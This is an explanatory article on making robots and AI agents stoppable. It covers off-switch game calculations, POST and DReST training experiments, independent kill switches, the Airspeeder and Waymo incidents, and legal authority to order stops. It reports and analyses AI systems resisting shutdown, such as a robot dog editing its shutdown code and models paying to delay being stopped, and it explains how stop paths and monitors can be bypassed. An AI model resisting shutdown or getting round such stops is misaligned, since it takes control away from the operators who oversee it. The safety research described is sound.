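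People make mistakes, however. If the person misjudges the papers with probability e, in either direction, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 4 − 0.4 × e × 5 = 2.4 − 4.4e

Waiting is worth more than 0.4 until e reaches about 45%. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.2, so the robot would throw out the papers without asking. A switch that works at random gives the robot no information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to a lightning strike.

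The robot's tolerance for mistakes shrinks quickly as it becomes more confident.

| Robot's probability that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Error rate above which it won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 90% | 3.10 | 3.60 | 12% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |

A completely certain robot would not defer to anyone who ever made mistakes. This is sometimes right, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the robot makes the same calculation when its confidence is misplaced, which is when people most need the switch. A cleaning robot that is 99% sure when it should be 60% sure will override a person who is wrong only one time in 50.

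The simple error rate also makes mistakes equally likely in trivial and serious decisions. In the paper's own model, a person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is the mathematical constant, not the error rate, and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 2, the person lets the robot throw out rubbish 88% of the time and throw out notes 8% of the time. Waiting is then worth 1.96, compared with 0.4 for acting at once.

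*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person is not fully rational, the robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences, and even then it may not keep it. The paper concludes that developers should avoid machine-learning models that don't represent their own uncertainty.

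A person who reasons perfectly can also stop a good action because the robot knows something they don't. Suppose the cleaning robot finds digital copies of most of the papers, which raises its estimate that they are rubbish to 95%. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 5 = 3.55. The person hasn't seen the copies, so they cautiously stop the robot every time the papers are notes and one time in five when the papers are rubbish. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 4 = 3.04, so the robot acts without asking. If it could show the person the copies, and the person then judged correctly, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. The robot would do this only if explaining reduced that value by less than 0.25.

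Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify a related gap in their model, where the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person values. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. If the person errs 10% of the time, waiting for the person's decision is worth 1.96, but blocking the switch and reading the papers could be worth up to 2.4.

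Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make a machine accept being switched off. They describe a machine that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by switching it off. In the off-switch game, the machine would treat that attempt as evidence that people don't value being drugged. This answers the example only if the machine interprets people's actions correctly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effect of misinterpretation to later work.

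### Having no preference about when the stop comes

Part of Thornley's argument that useful agents will resist shutdown assumes that an agent can compare any two prospects. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that can't always do this. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. A delivery robot trained this way would prefer delivering two parcels before a noon shutdown to delivering one, but it would have no preference between delivering one parcel before a noon shutdown and delivering five before a shutdown at three.

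Having no preference between two outcomes differs from ranking them equally. If the robot ranked the noon and three o'clock outcomes equally, an extra parcel before noon would make it prefer the noon shutdown and give it a reason to cause it. Under POST, the robot would still have no preference after the extra parcel was added. In practice, this means that it chooses between the two at random.

Most real actions change the probability of a stop without fixing its time. For these cases, Thornley derives a rule called Neutrality+ from POST and some further conditions. When two options leave the same shutdown times possible, the agent adds up the expected scores for those times and picks the option with the higher sum. It ignores how likely each time is. Suppose that disabling the delivery robot's stop control costs 0.05 and leaves a tiny chance that a stop still gets through:

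Leave the control alone: 0 (stopped) + 1 (not stopped) = 1

Disable it: −0.05 (stopped) + 0.95 (not stopped) = 0.90

The robot leaves the control alone because the 0.3 chance of a stop is no longer part of its calculation. By the same rule, the robot would gain nothing by repairing a broken stop receiver if the repair changed only the chance of a stop. It therefore shares some of the weakness that Soares and colleagues found in indifference.

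Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a training method for this, called DReST. A simulated agent collects coins on a small grid until it is shut down, and one cell contains a button that delays the shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times with no memory of earlier rounds. For a coin of value c, it receives:

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

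In this formula, i is the number of the current round, n is the number of earlier rounds with the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of lengths available. The constant λ is less than 1, and m is the most the agent could collect in a round of that length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short round worth as much as a perfect long one.

With two lengths and λ at 0.9, an agent that has played three long rounds would receive 85% of the usual reward for a fourth long round and 117% for a short one. Alternating would earn it the most, but it can't remember which length it chose last, so its best strategy is to choose each length half the time and collect as many coins as possible in either case.

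The first experiments used simple agents on a single grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new ones. It also trained a language model on written grid descriptions with five possible answers. Usefulness was measured as the share of available coins the agent collected in a round of the chosen length. Neutrality measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent splits its choices evenly and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

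| System | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Grid agent trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

A neutrality of about 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length 79% of the time, so the grid agents still noticeably favoured one length. They scored 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) higher on usefulness than agents trained with ordinary rewards. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept these agents from memorising the training grids. The language model's perfect score is less impressive, since it only had to choose from five written answers.

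A forum post on a later version of this work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a harder test in which language models could pay to influence when they were shut down. DReST training lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. An agent that fully satisfied Neutrality+ would never pay merely to change the odds of a shutdown, so the training achieved only part of its aim.

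After training, the share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. With the trained models, an operator could therefore remove nearly all of this behaviour by always taking the most likely answer, but this would also remove the random choice between lengths that the method depends on.

### What the designs cost

Thorstad objects that agents trained with DReST give up too much performance. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before its normal shutdown, or press the delay button and reach one worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses and collects 4, while a neutral agent presses half the time and averages 3. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares each round only with the best round of the same length. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent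 would average 51. The value lost has no upper limit, although with two equally likely lengths it stays below half of what the ordinary agent collects.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will be richer if you don't pay, whether or not you go to jail, but it leaves out that paying makes jail less likely. The agent's reasoning similarly leaves out that pressing the button would give it more time to collect coins.

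Cullen and colleagues concede that the total number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximized that total would prefer longer rounds, and they argue that such an agent is liable to resist shutdown. They also rely on Thornley's argument that agents satisfying Neutrality+ can be useful in the ordinary sense. For example, a neutral delivery robot would still choose the quicker of two routes, because that route is better whether or not somebody stops the robot later.

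The objection is therefore strongest where a robot ought to keep itself running. If the designers of a patrol robot count a flat battery as a shutdown, recharging only delays the shutdown, and a neutral robot would make no effort to do it. If they count only the operator's stop as a shutdown, a flat battery just makes the robot patrol badly, so it has a reason to recharge. The loss in performance depends heavily on this definition, and tests on coin-collecting grids can't show how large it would be in a real yard.

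The other designs have drawbacks too. The warehouse robot that learns to ignore interruptions keeps going out in the rain for an average reward of 0.5, when it could get 0.6 indoors. In the off-switch game, designers can make a robot wait more often by exaggerating its uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value of its work, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The compensated delivery robot loses nothing in its normal work, since it acts as if nobody will ever press the button, but it leaves its brakes untested.

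Thorstad argues that whether such drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how likely machines are to resist being stopped and what harm they would do. These designs have no benefit in a route planner that can't affect whether it is stopped. They could be more useful in a robot whose language model can edit its shutdown code, as the model controlling Palisade's robot dog could.

None of the papers describing these designs reports a trial on a physical robot. Soares and colleagues present their design as a toy model and say they don't expect anyone to attach such buttons to real machines. Cullen and colleagues count only three proposals with experimental support: safe interruptibility, DReST, and a change to training that makes an agent behave as if it could refuse a shutdown request without any loss, but accept the request when it comes.

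Each method would be difficult to use on a real robot for a different reason. Compensation requires a utility function that engineers can edit, and a language model doesn't have one. The off-switch game requires a robot that accurately estimates its own uncertainty and people's reliability. DReST requires the robot to start from the same situation many times without remembering the last attempt, which is easy to arrange on a grid but hard in a yard where the light and weather change.

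A simple first trial would repeat Palisade's physical robot dog test, which had ten runs, using the same model before and after DReST training. If the training cut the rate of resistance from 30% to 15%, researchers would need about 120 runs with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

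## Stops that do not depend on the robot's cooperation

An independent stop path halts a robot through parts that its planner can't control. It can therefore work whether the robot has misread its instruction or is resisting, even if the designs in the previous section fail to change what the robot's software selects.

### A receiver and a relay

For the patrol robot, the simplest version is a small radio receiver that controls a relay (an electrically operated switch) in the cable between the battery and the motors. When the operator presses a button on a handset, the relay opens and cuts power to the motors, even if the planner keeps sending speed targets.

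The receiver needs its own battery, so that a fault in the main supply can't disable it. It also needs its own antenna and frequency, because the command link may already have failed when the operator wants to stop the robot. It should run on its own chip, since a crashed computer can't process a stop order. The planner must not be able to change the receiver's software or settings. The robot dog in Palisade's test could resist shutdown because it could edit its shutdown code. If the robot has arms, the receiver also has to be out of their reach.

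The receiver and the planner still share a casing, a motor cable and a location, so a hard knock, a flood or a steel shed can affect both. The relay's contacts can also weld shut, so designers can put two relays in series and check after each stop that both have opened.

The stop path can also fail, and the wiring determines what happens when it does. If the relay needs current to stay closed, a flat receiver battery stops the robot. If it needs current to open, the robot keeps running without a working stop, and nobody may notice until an emergency. The first arrangement is better for a wheeled robot in a yard, because a needless halt interrupts the patrol for only a few minutes.

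### Flight termination

A flight termination system ends an unmanned aircraft's flight, for example by stopping its motors or opening a parachute. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes one such system that failed in England in 2019 even though it had its own battery and radio frequency.

The Airspeeder was a 95-kilogram drone with four rotors, built by the Australian company Alauda. On 4 July 2019 it was performing at Goodwood Aerodrome in front of about 200 guests. The pilot lost control about a minute after take-off, and a colleague tried the kill switch, which had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

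The kill switch worked by opening a relay that supplied power to the flight controller, which would leave the motors without commands. Its receiver had a separate battery and used 433 MHz, while the pilot's link used 915 MHz. But both sets of electronics were in the same box, which had come from another Airspeeder that had landed hard the day before. The kill switch was a prototyping board with loose jumper wires.

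The crew had tested the switch successfully before take-off. They had checked radio reception around the site the previous day, but only for the pilot's link and with the box outside the aircraft, so they couldn't tell from this check whether the aluminium frame blocked the signal. The kill switch had no return signal to show it was still connected. Its relay needed current to open, so the drone would keep flying if the switch failed. Alauda had chosen this wiring so a faulty switch wouldn't bring down a working drone.

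The AAIB concluded that the opposite wiring would have been safer over an empty display area, because a failed switch would then have dropped the drone there. But the same wiring could kill someone if the drone were over a town. The drone had no flight recorder, so the investigators couldn't establish exactly why control was lost. They found the relay and a power lead detached from the kill switch, but the crash may have torn them off. Once these were reattached, the switch worked every time.

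A working switch would also have had to act quickly. At the permitted speed of 11 m/s and height of 20 metres, the drone would travel 22 metres as it fell. To keep it within the 45-metre buffer zone, somebody would have had to operate the switch within 2.1 seconds. During the display the drone reached 25 m/s. At that speed, it would have travelled 50 metres as it fell, even if the switch had acted instantly.

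### Controllers that take over

Cutting the power is a poor way to stop an aircraft or a humanoid robot, which would fall over. An alternative is to keep the motors on and give control to simpler software. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes systems in which a monitor watches the machine and a backup controller takes over when the main one is about to break a safety limit.

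In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a hard turn. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times ordering him to recover, but he couldn't respond. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up when it was less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The monitor has to act before the machine reaches the limit, while the backup can still keep it from crossing. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

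Suppose the patrol robot approaches the open gate at 1.5 m/s and its monitor checks 20 times a second. Braking at 2 m/s² takes 0.56 metres, and the robot covers another 0.08 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to take over at least 0.64 metres before the gate. The monitor needs only the robot's position and speed, not the planner's goal. Engineers can verify the short braking routine without verifying the planner, and don't have to repeat the work when the planner changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of arrangement as a practical addition to testing, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

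Any such guarantee depends on how well the engineers' model describes the real machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a takeover system on a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They introduced faults into the main controller and varied how far ahead the monitor predicted. In an idealised simulation, predicting 0.05 seconds ahead kept the robot within that limit. With the same setting, the real robot strayed 5.4 to 11.4 metres from its path.

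When the system predicted 0.5 seconds ahead, each of two backup controllers kept the robot within its limit when used alone. When the system could switch between them, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Only predicting 0.75 seconds ahead kept every combination within a metre. Looking further ahead makes the backup take over earlier, sometimes when the main controller would have recovered. Jäger and colleagues also used the system to supervise a neural network trained to copy human driving. In three runs on an urban track, with the system predicting 0.6 seconds ahead, the robot never strayed more than 0.42 metres.

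Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) point out in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* that when the takeover controller runs on the same computer as the planner, as in the original version of this design, an operating system fault can crash both. They propose a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the whole computer unless the software keeps resetting the timer. After a restart, the computer reloads its programs from memory that nothing can alter while the robot is running. This works if the computer restarts before the robot gets into danger, which small control computers can often do.

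Abdi and colleagues assume that a fault may silence the backup but won't change its output, and that the sensors remain correct. An intruder or a resisting planner with write access could violate the first assumption. The second assumption matters even if the backup has its own computer, because a false position reading would make the monitor protect the wrong boundary. The table shows which parts should be separate in each kind of stop.

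| | Receiver and relay | Takeover controller | Flight termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Own battery | Supply that survives a planner fault | Own battery |
| Radio | Own frequency and antenna | None needed for automatic takeover | Own frequency and antenna |
| Processor | Own chip | Own computer | Own chip |
| Write access | None for the planner | None for the planner, including to the limits | None for the flight software |
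| Often still shared | Casing, motor cable, location | Sensors, motors, brakes | Airframe, vibration, location |

A takeover controller enforces only the limits its designers set. If an operator cancels a patrol and the robot keeps patrolling inside the yard, it crosses no boundary, so the controller takes over only if the operator's stop order is also set to trigger a takeover.

### Permits that expire

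The stops described so far need either a message to arrive or a monitor to detect a broken limit. An expiring permit needs neither. The robot may move only while it keeps receiving signed permits, and the stop receiver cuts the power when the latest one expires. A lost-link timeout works similarly, but it often runs in the planner's own software.

With a 5-second permit, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels at most 10 metres after contact ends, then 1 more metre while braking at 2 m/s². A shorter permit reduces the distance but causes more needless stops. Like the earlier heartbeat example, the table assumes that one message in ten is lost at random.

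| Permit | Renewals sent | Furthest travel after contact ends | Average time between needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 per second | 11 m | 31 hours |
| 3 seconds | 1 per second | 7 m | 18 minutes |
| 1 second | 1 per second | 3 m | 10 seconds |
| 1 second | 5 per second | 3 m | 6 hours |

Sending renewals more often makes short permits practical, but it helps less than the last row suggests because real losses come in clusters. Needless stops also become more frequent as the fleet grows. With 100 robots on 5-second permits, one would occur about every 19 minutes.

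Each permit has to be valid for one robot and usable only once, or an attacker could record it and replay it later. To ensure this, the receiver can send a random number, which the operator's system signs and returns. If the five seconds start when the receiver sends the number, a delayed reply shortens the permit instead of extending it.

Boston Dynamics offers something similar for Spot, its four-legged robot. According to the company's *E-Stop Service*, Spot's motors can run only while designated programs on other computers keep checking in. Each program can allow power, cut it immediately, or have the robot try to sit down first. If any program misses a check-in, Spot turns off motor power, according to *Robot Services*, also from Boston Dynamics.

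Spot's check-in tests the link but does not authenticate the program that answers. The robot sends a number, and the program must return it with every binary digit flipped, which anyone who knows the rule can do. Spot authenticates its users separately. The developer chooses the time limit, which can be as long as 65,530 seconds (about 18 hours) for the one type of check-in that the robot's firmware verifies. Since software version 3.3, Spot can operate without the check-in service.

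If a console renews a permit automatically, the renewal shows only that the console is switched on, not that anyone is watching. A person or a separate monitor has to be able to stop the renewals.

An aircraft may crash when its permit ends. Even so, the AAIB considered that the Airspeeder's kill switch would have been safer if it had activated automatically as soon as the pilot's link failed, because the drone would then have fallen inside the protected area.

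### Two channels with a shared cause

An operator who doesn't trust a single stop path can install two. Suppose each fails once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 demands. If some failures share a cause, the probability that both fail is:

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the failure probability of each channel and β is the share of its failures that also disable the other. If p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, both channels fail with probability 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about once in 1,000 demands. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which represents shared failures. A third channel exposed to the same cause would hardly help, since shared failures would still disable all three once in 1,000 demands. Reducing β to 0.01 would lower the combined rate to about once in 5,000.

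The Airspeeder shows how such causes can go unnoticed. Alauda told the regulator that its flight controls and kill switch provided "a huge level of built-in technical redundancy". The AAIB disagreed, because neither system had a backup that could do the same job. The hard landing the day before could also have damaged both circuit boards, though the investigators didn't establish that it had.

Testing more often can help more than adding hardware. If a channel fails silently after an average of M hours and staff test it every T hours, the chance of finding it broken in an emergency is about T ÷ 2M. For a channel that fails after an average of 1,000 hours, testing every 20 hours makes that chance about 1%, and testing every two hours cuts it to about 0.1%. A return signal from the receiver would reveal some failures immediately, including a lost connection like the one that may have disabled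 the Airspeeder's switch.

### The stop as a means of attack

The main objection to a remote stop is that an attacker could use it. Somebody who obtained the operator's key could halt a robot on a level crossing or stop a whole fleet at once. Adding a radio receiver also gives intruders another way into the robot.

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth interface used to set up Wi-Fi on robots from the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw gave an attacker complete control of two robot dog models and two humanoid models. According to the researchers, an infected robot could also take over others within Bluetooth range.

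Red Hot Cyber reports that the researchers began contacting Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025).

Another researcher disclosed two new flaws in the Unitree G1 EDU humanoid in August 2026. The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware release fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* notes that the researcher had tested the attack's spread between robots on only two machines, and that Unitree had repaired a related flaw in its cloud service within about two months.

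None of these reports describes a flaw in a stop channel. But an intruder with complete control of the robot can steer it and disable any stop that runs on its main computer, so the flaws are also a reason to keep the stop path separate from that computer.

Makers can also keep remote access that owners don't know about. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes a web service that let anyone who found it locate Unitree's Go1 robot dogs and watch their cameras without logging in. If the owner hadn't changed the default password, an attacker could control the dog too. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw*, Unitree says hackers illegally obtained the keys to an outside company's service used by the Go1, a model it has discontinued. The company also says its robots work offline unless the user connects them. But the keys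 were useful only because the robots had a remote connection.

Authentication can keep attackers from sending false stop orders. The receiver rejects any order without a valid signature, and giving each robot its own key prevents one theft from exposing the whole fleet. But this check can block a genuine stop if the operator has lost the key. Expiring permits reduce that risk because the robot stops when its permit runs out, so an operator who can't sign anything can stop it by sending nothing. An attacker could also stop the robot by jamming the permits, but would need a transmitter within radio range.

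A physical stop button on the robot can't be attacked by radio. Anyone nearby can press it, including a vandal, but only on one robot at a time. It doesn't help when the robot is out of reach or dangerous to approach, so it can complement a remote stop but can't always replace it.

The third reply is to connect the receiver to the robot only by a wire to the relay, so that somebody who takes over the receiver can cut the power but can't steer the robot. They could also block a genuine stop by keeping the relay closed, which is why a second relay needs a different receiver and key. Stopping a robot can still be dangerous, as it was when the robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in traffic.

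### What an independent stop cannot do

An independent stop ends motion, but it can't undo harm the robot has already done. A patrol robot that halts on someone's foot still has to be lifted off, and cutting its power may make it harder to move.

A relay also stops a robot wherever it happens to be, even if that place is unsafe. If the Airspeeder's switch had started working again during the climb, using it would have dropped the 95-kilogram drone wherever the wind had carried it. The drone drifted towards Chichester, a city of about 27,000 people. A takeover controller can bring a robot to a better place to stop, but only with working sensors and enough power to get there.

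A remote stop order can't reach a robot that is out of range. On 2 May 2020, a 25-kilogram experimental aircraft flew away during a test in Latvia with enough fuel for 90 hours, according to the AAIB. At its speed of about 70 km/h, it could have travelled 6,300 kilometres. The airspace around Riga's airport was closed during the search, and the aircraft was found in a tree 13 days after the flight began. Once such an aircraft leaves radio range, only something on board, such as a permit that expires or a takeover controller, can end the flight before the fuel runs out.

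## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

A working stop path still needs someone to use it. Suppose the patrol robot leaves through the gate at three in the morning. A neighbour sees it in the road but has no handset. The guard has a handset, but a bad satellite fix makes the console show the robot inside the fence. A police officer who drives up has the authority to order any vehicle to halt, but the robot can't receive police orders. The robot's maker could disable it over the internet but doesn't know that anything is wrong. The robot keeps going because nobody who knows it is outside has the means to stop it.

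### Four questions about a stop

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping a machine is a legal and institutional practice as well as a technical one.

| Dimension | Question | The patrol robot in the road |
|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can people stop, how quickly and with what side effects? | The guard and the maker have the means |
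| Interruption authority | Who may order a stop, and who may object? | The guard and the officer may order one |
| Epistemic triggers | What evidence justifies a stop? | The robot is outside the fence |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | Only the neighbour and the officer can see the robot, and the guard may not believe them |

Who should be allowed to order a stop depends on how dangerous stopping is. Anyone may stop an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. Halting a chemical plant abruptly can release toxic gas, so US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. California's refinery rules let any employee recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge may order one. On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it, so passengers, drivers and controllers share the authority.

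Robots can resemble any of the three. A patrol robot in a yard is like an escalator, and a drone over a crowd is more like a chemical plant. A robotaxi fleet is partly like a railway, since one stopped car can block the others.

### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

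Everyone who passed had the means and the authority to stop the escalator, and could see the danger without special knowledge. The transit authority later ran a campaign reminding riders to press the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. We can't tell from one case whether the campaign made the difference, because the death had also been in the news.

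Publicizing a stop button can invite misuse. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize the stop buttons on its escalators, because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

Trained people with a clear duty to stop can also fail to do so. According to a Flight Safety Foundation report cited by Perez, pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to climb away and try again. A guard who has watched a patrol robot work correctly for a year may likewise hesitate to stop it. This is a reason to add a monitor or an expiring permit, which can stop the robot without anyone deciding to.

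### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently of each other. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it had been feasible. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

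In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The table shows what stopped it in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

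The 80% figure depends on a strict definition of a stop. In 2016, a security robot patrolling a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. The definition excludes this case because the harm was already complete, but it includes Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The two cases look alike, so the definition seems hard to apply consistently.

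The database also covers only incidents and near misses, and people are less likely to report a robot that somebody halted in time. The figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that a misbehaving robot will go unstopped.

The study is more useful on why stops didn't happen. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, usually the legal authority to carry it out or compel it. That pattern reversed for physical harms and for agentic systems, which pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision.

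| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 |
| Physical harm by an agentic system | 2 | 22 |

Eighteen of the 51 cases in the second row involved chatbots and similar systems, and most of those concerned self-harm or bad medical advice. Only 15 involved vehicles and nine involved robots, so the evidence about moving machines is limited. It is consistent with the Airspeeder accident at Goodwood, where nobody disputed that the crew was allowed to stop its own drone, but the kill switch didn't work.

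The classification has its own uncertainties. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which a measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa for feasibility was 0.32, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 41% of incidents.

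Perez settled the disagreements partly by reviewing cases himself and partly by applying rules he had fixed in advance. Those rules resolved the closest cases against his argument. He also rechecked 24 difficult or high-stakes cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five. He has no agreement figure for the split between missing authority and missing technology. Under another rule, he counted deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, which raises the overall total of 506 but matters little for robots.

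Stops were more common the more autonomous the system was, rising from 18% of incidents with non-agentic tools to 32% with agentic systems. The data can't show whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because such machines are more dangerous.

The study classifies only two of its 1,213 incidents as systems resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. That classification is doubtful, because driving off doesn't show that the software had recognised an order to stay.

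### What the law requires of makers and operators

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation, and the other four apply to a service or its use.

In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. In Vietnam, developers and providers must correct, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident. The authorities can also require a suspension.

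The survey understates governments' authority over robots because it leaves out laws on existing activities such as driving. A Texas law, for example, requires a state department to suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operational condition.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must enable the people overseeing a system to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system, which for a robot is normally the operator, must suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. It must also inform the maker or distributor and the authorities.

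No public authority can use Article 14 to order a stop. An authority can require a company to correct or withdraw a dangerous system, or to disable its use, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. In an emergency, the operator therefore decides whether to stop its robots, and it loses income while they stand still. Perez objects that the operator also has no independent way to discover risks that the maker's instructions leave out.

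The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, is closer to the patrol robot's case and is due to apply from January 2027. Where relevant, it requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or indirectly, for example by camera. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

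The regulation excludes most road vehicles, aircraft and seagoing vessels, as well as machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. Robotaxis, delivery drones and naval drone boats therefore need other rules.

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that their commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. False position data could defeat this safeguard, as with a takeover controller.

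### Waymo and the California freeways

In November 2026, the police, a regulator and Waymo all had to deal with the same robotaxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, develops the driving software and runs the fleet, so it is both maker and operator.

Waymo had already issued a safety recall earlier in the year because its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. It resumed freeway service in the summer after identifying "an area of improvement", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

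The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

One of the cars also tried to pass a rolling roadblock. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this maneuver, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that crews can clear the road ahead. The Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder to overtake before the police blocked its way.

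California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. On 18 November, Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. Later that week it filed two safety recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

The first safety recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a software remedy at the end of November, and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. The second concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Engadget, citing Reuters, reports that Waymo sent out a software update for this earlier in November, after a collision involving an officer directing traffic.

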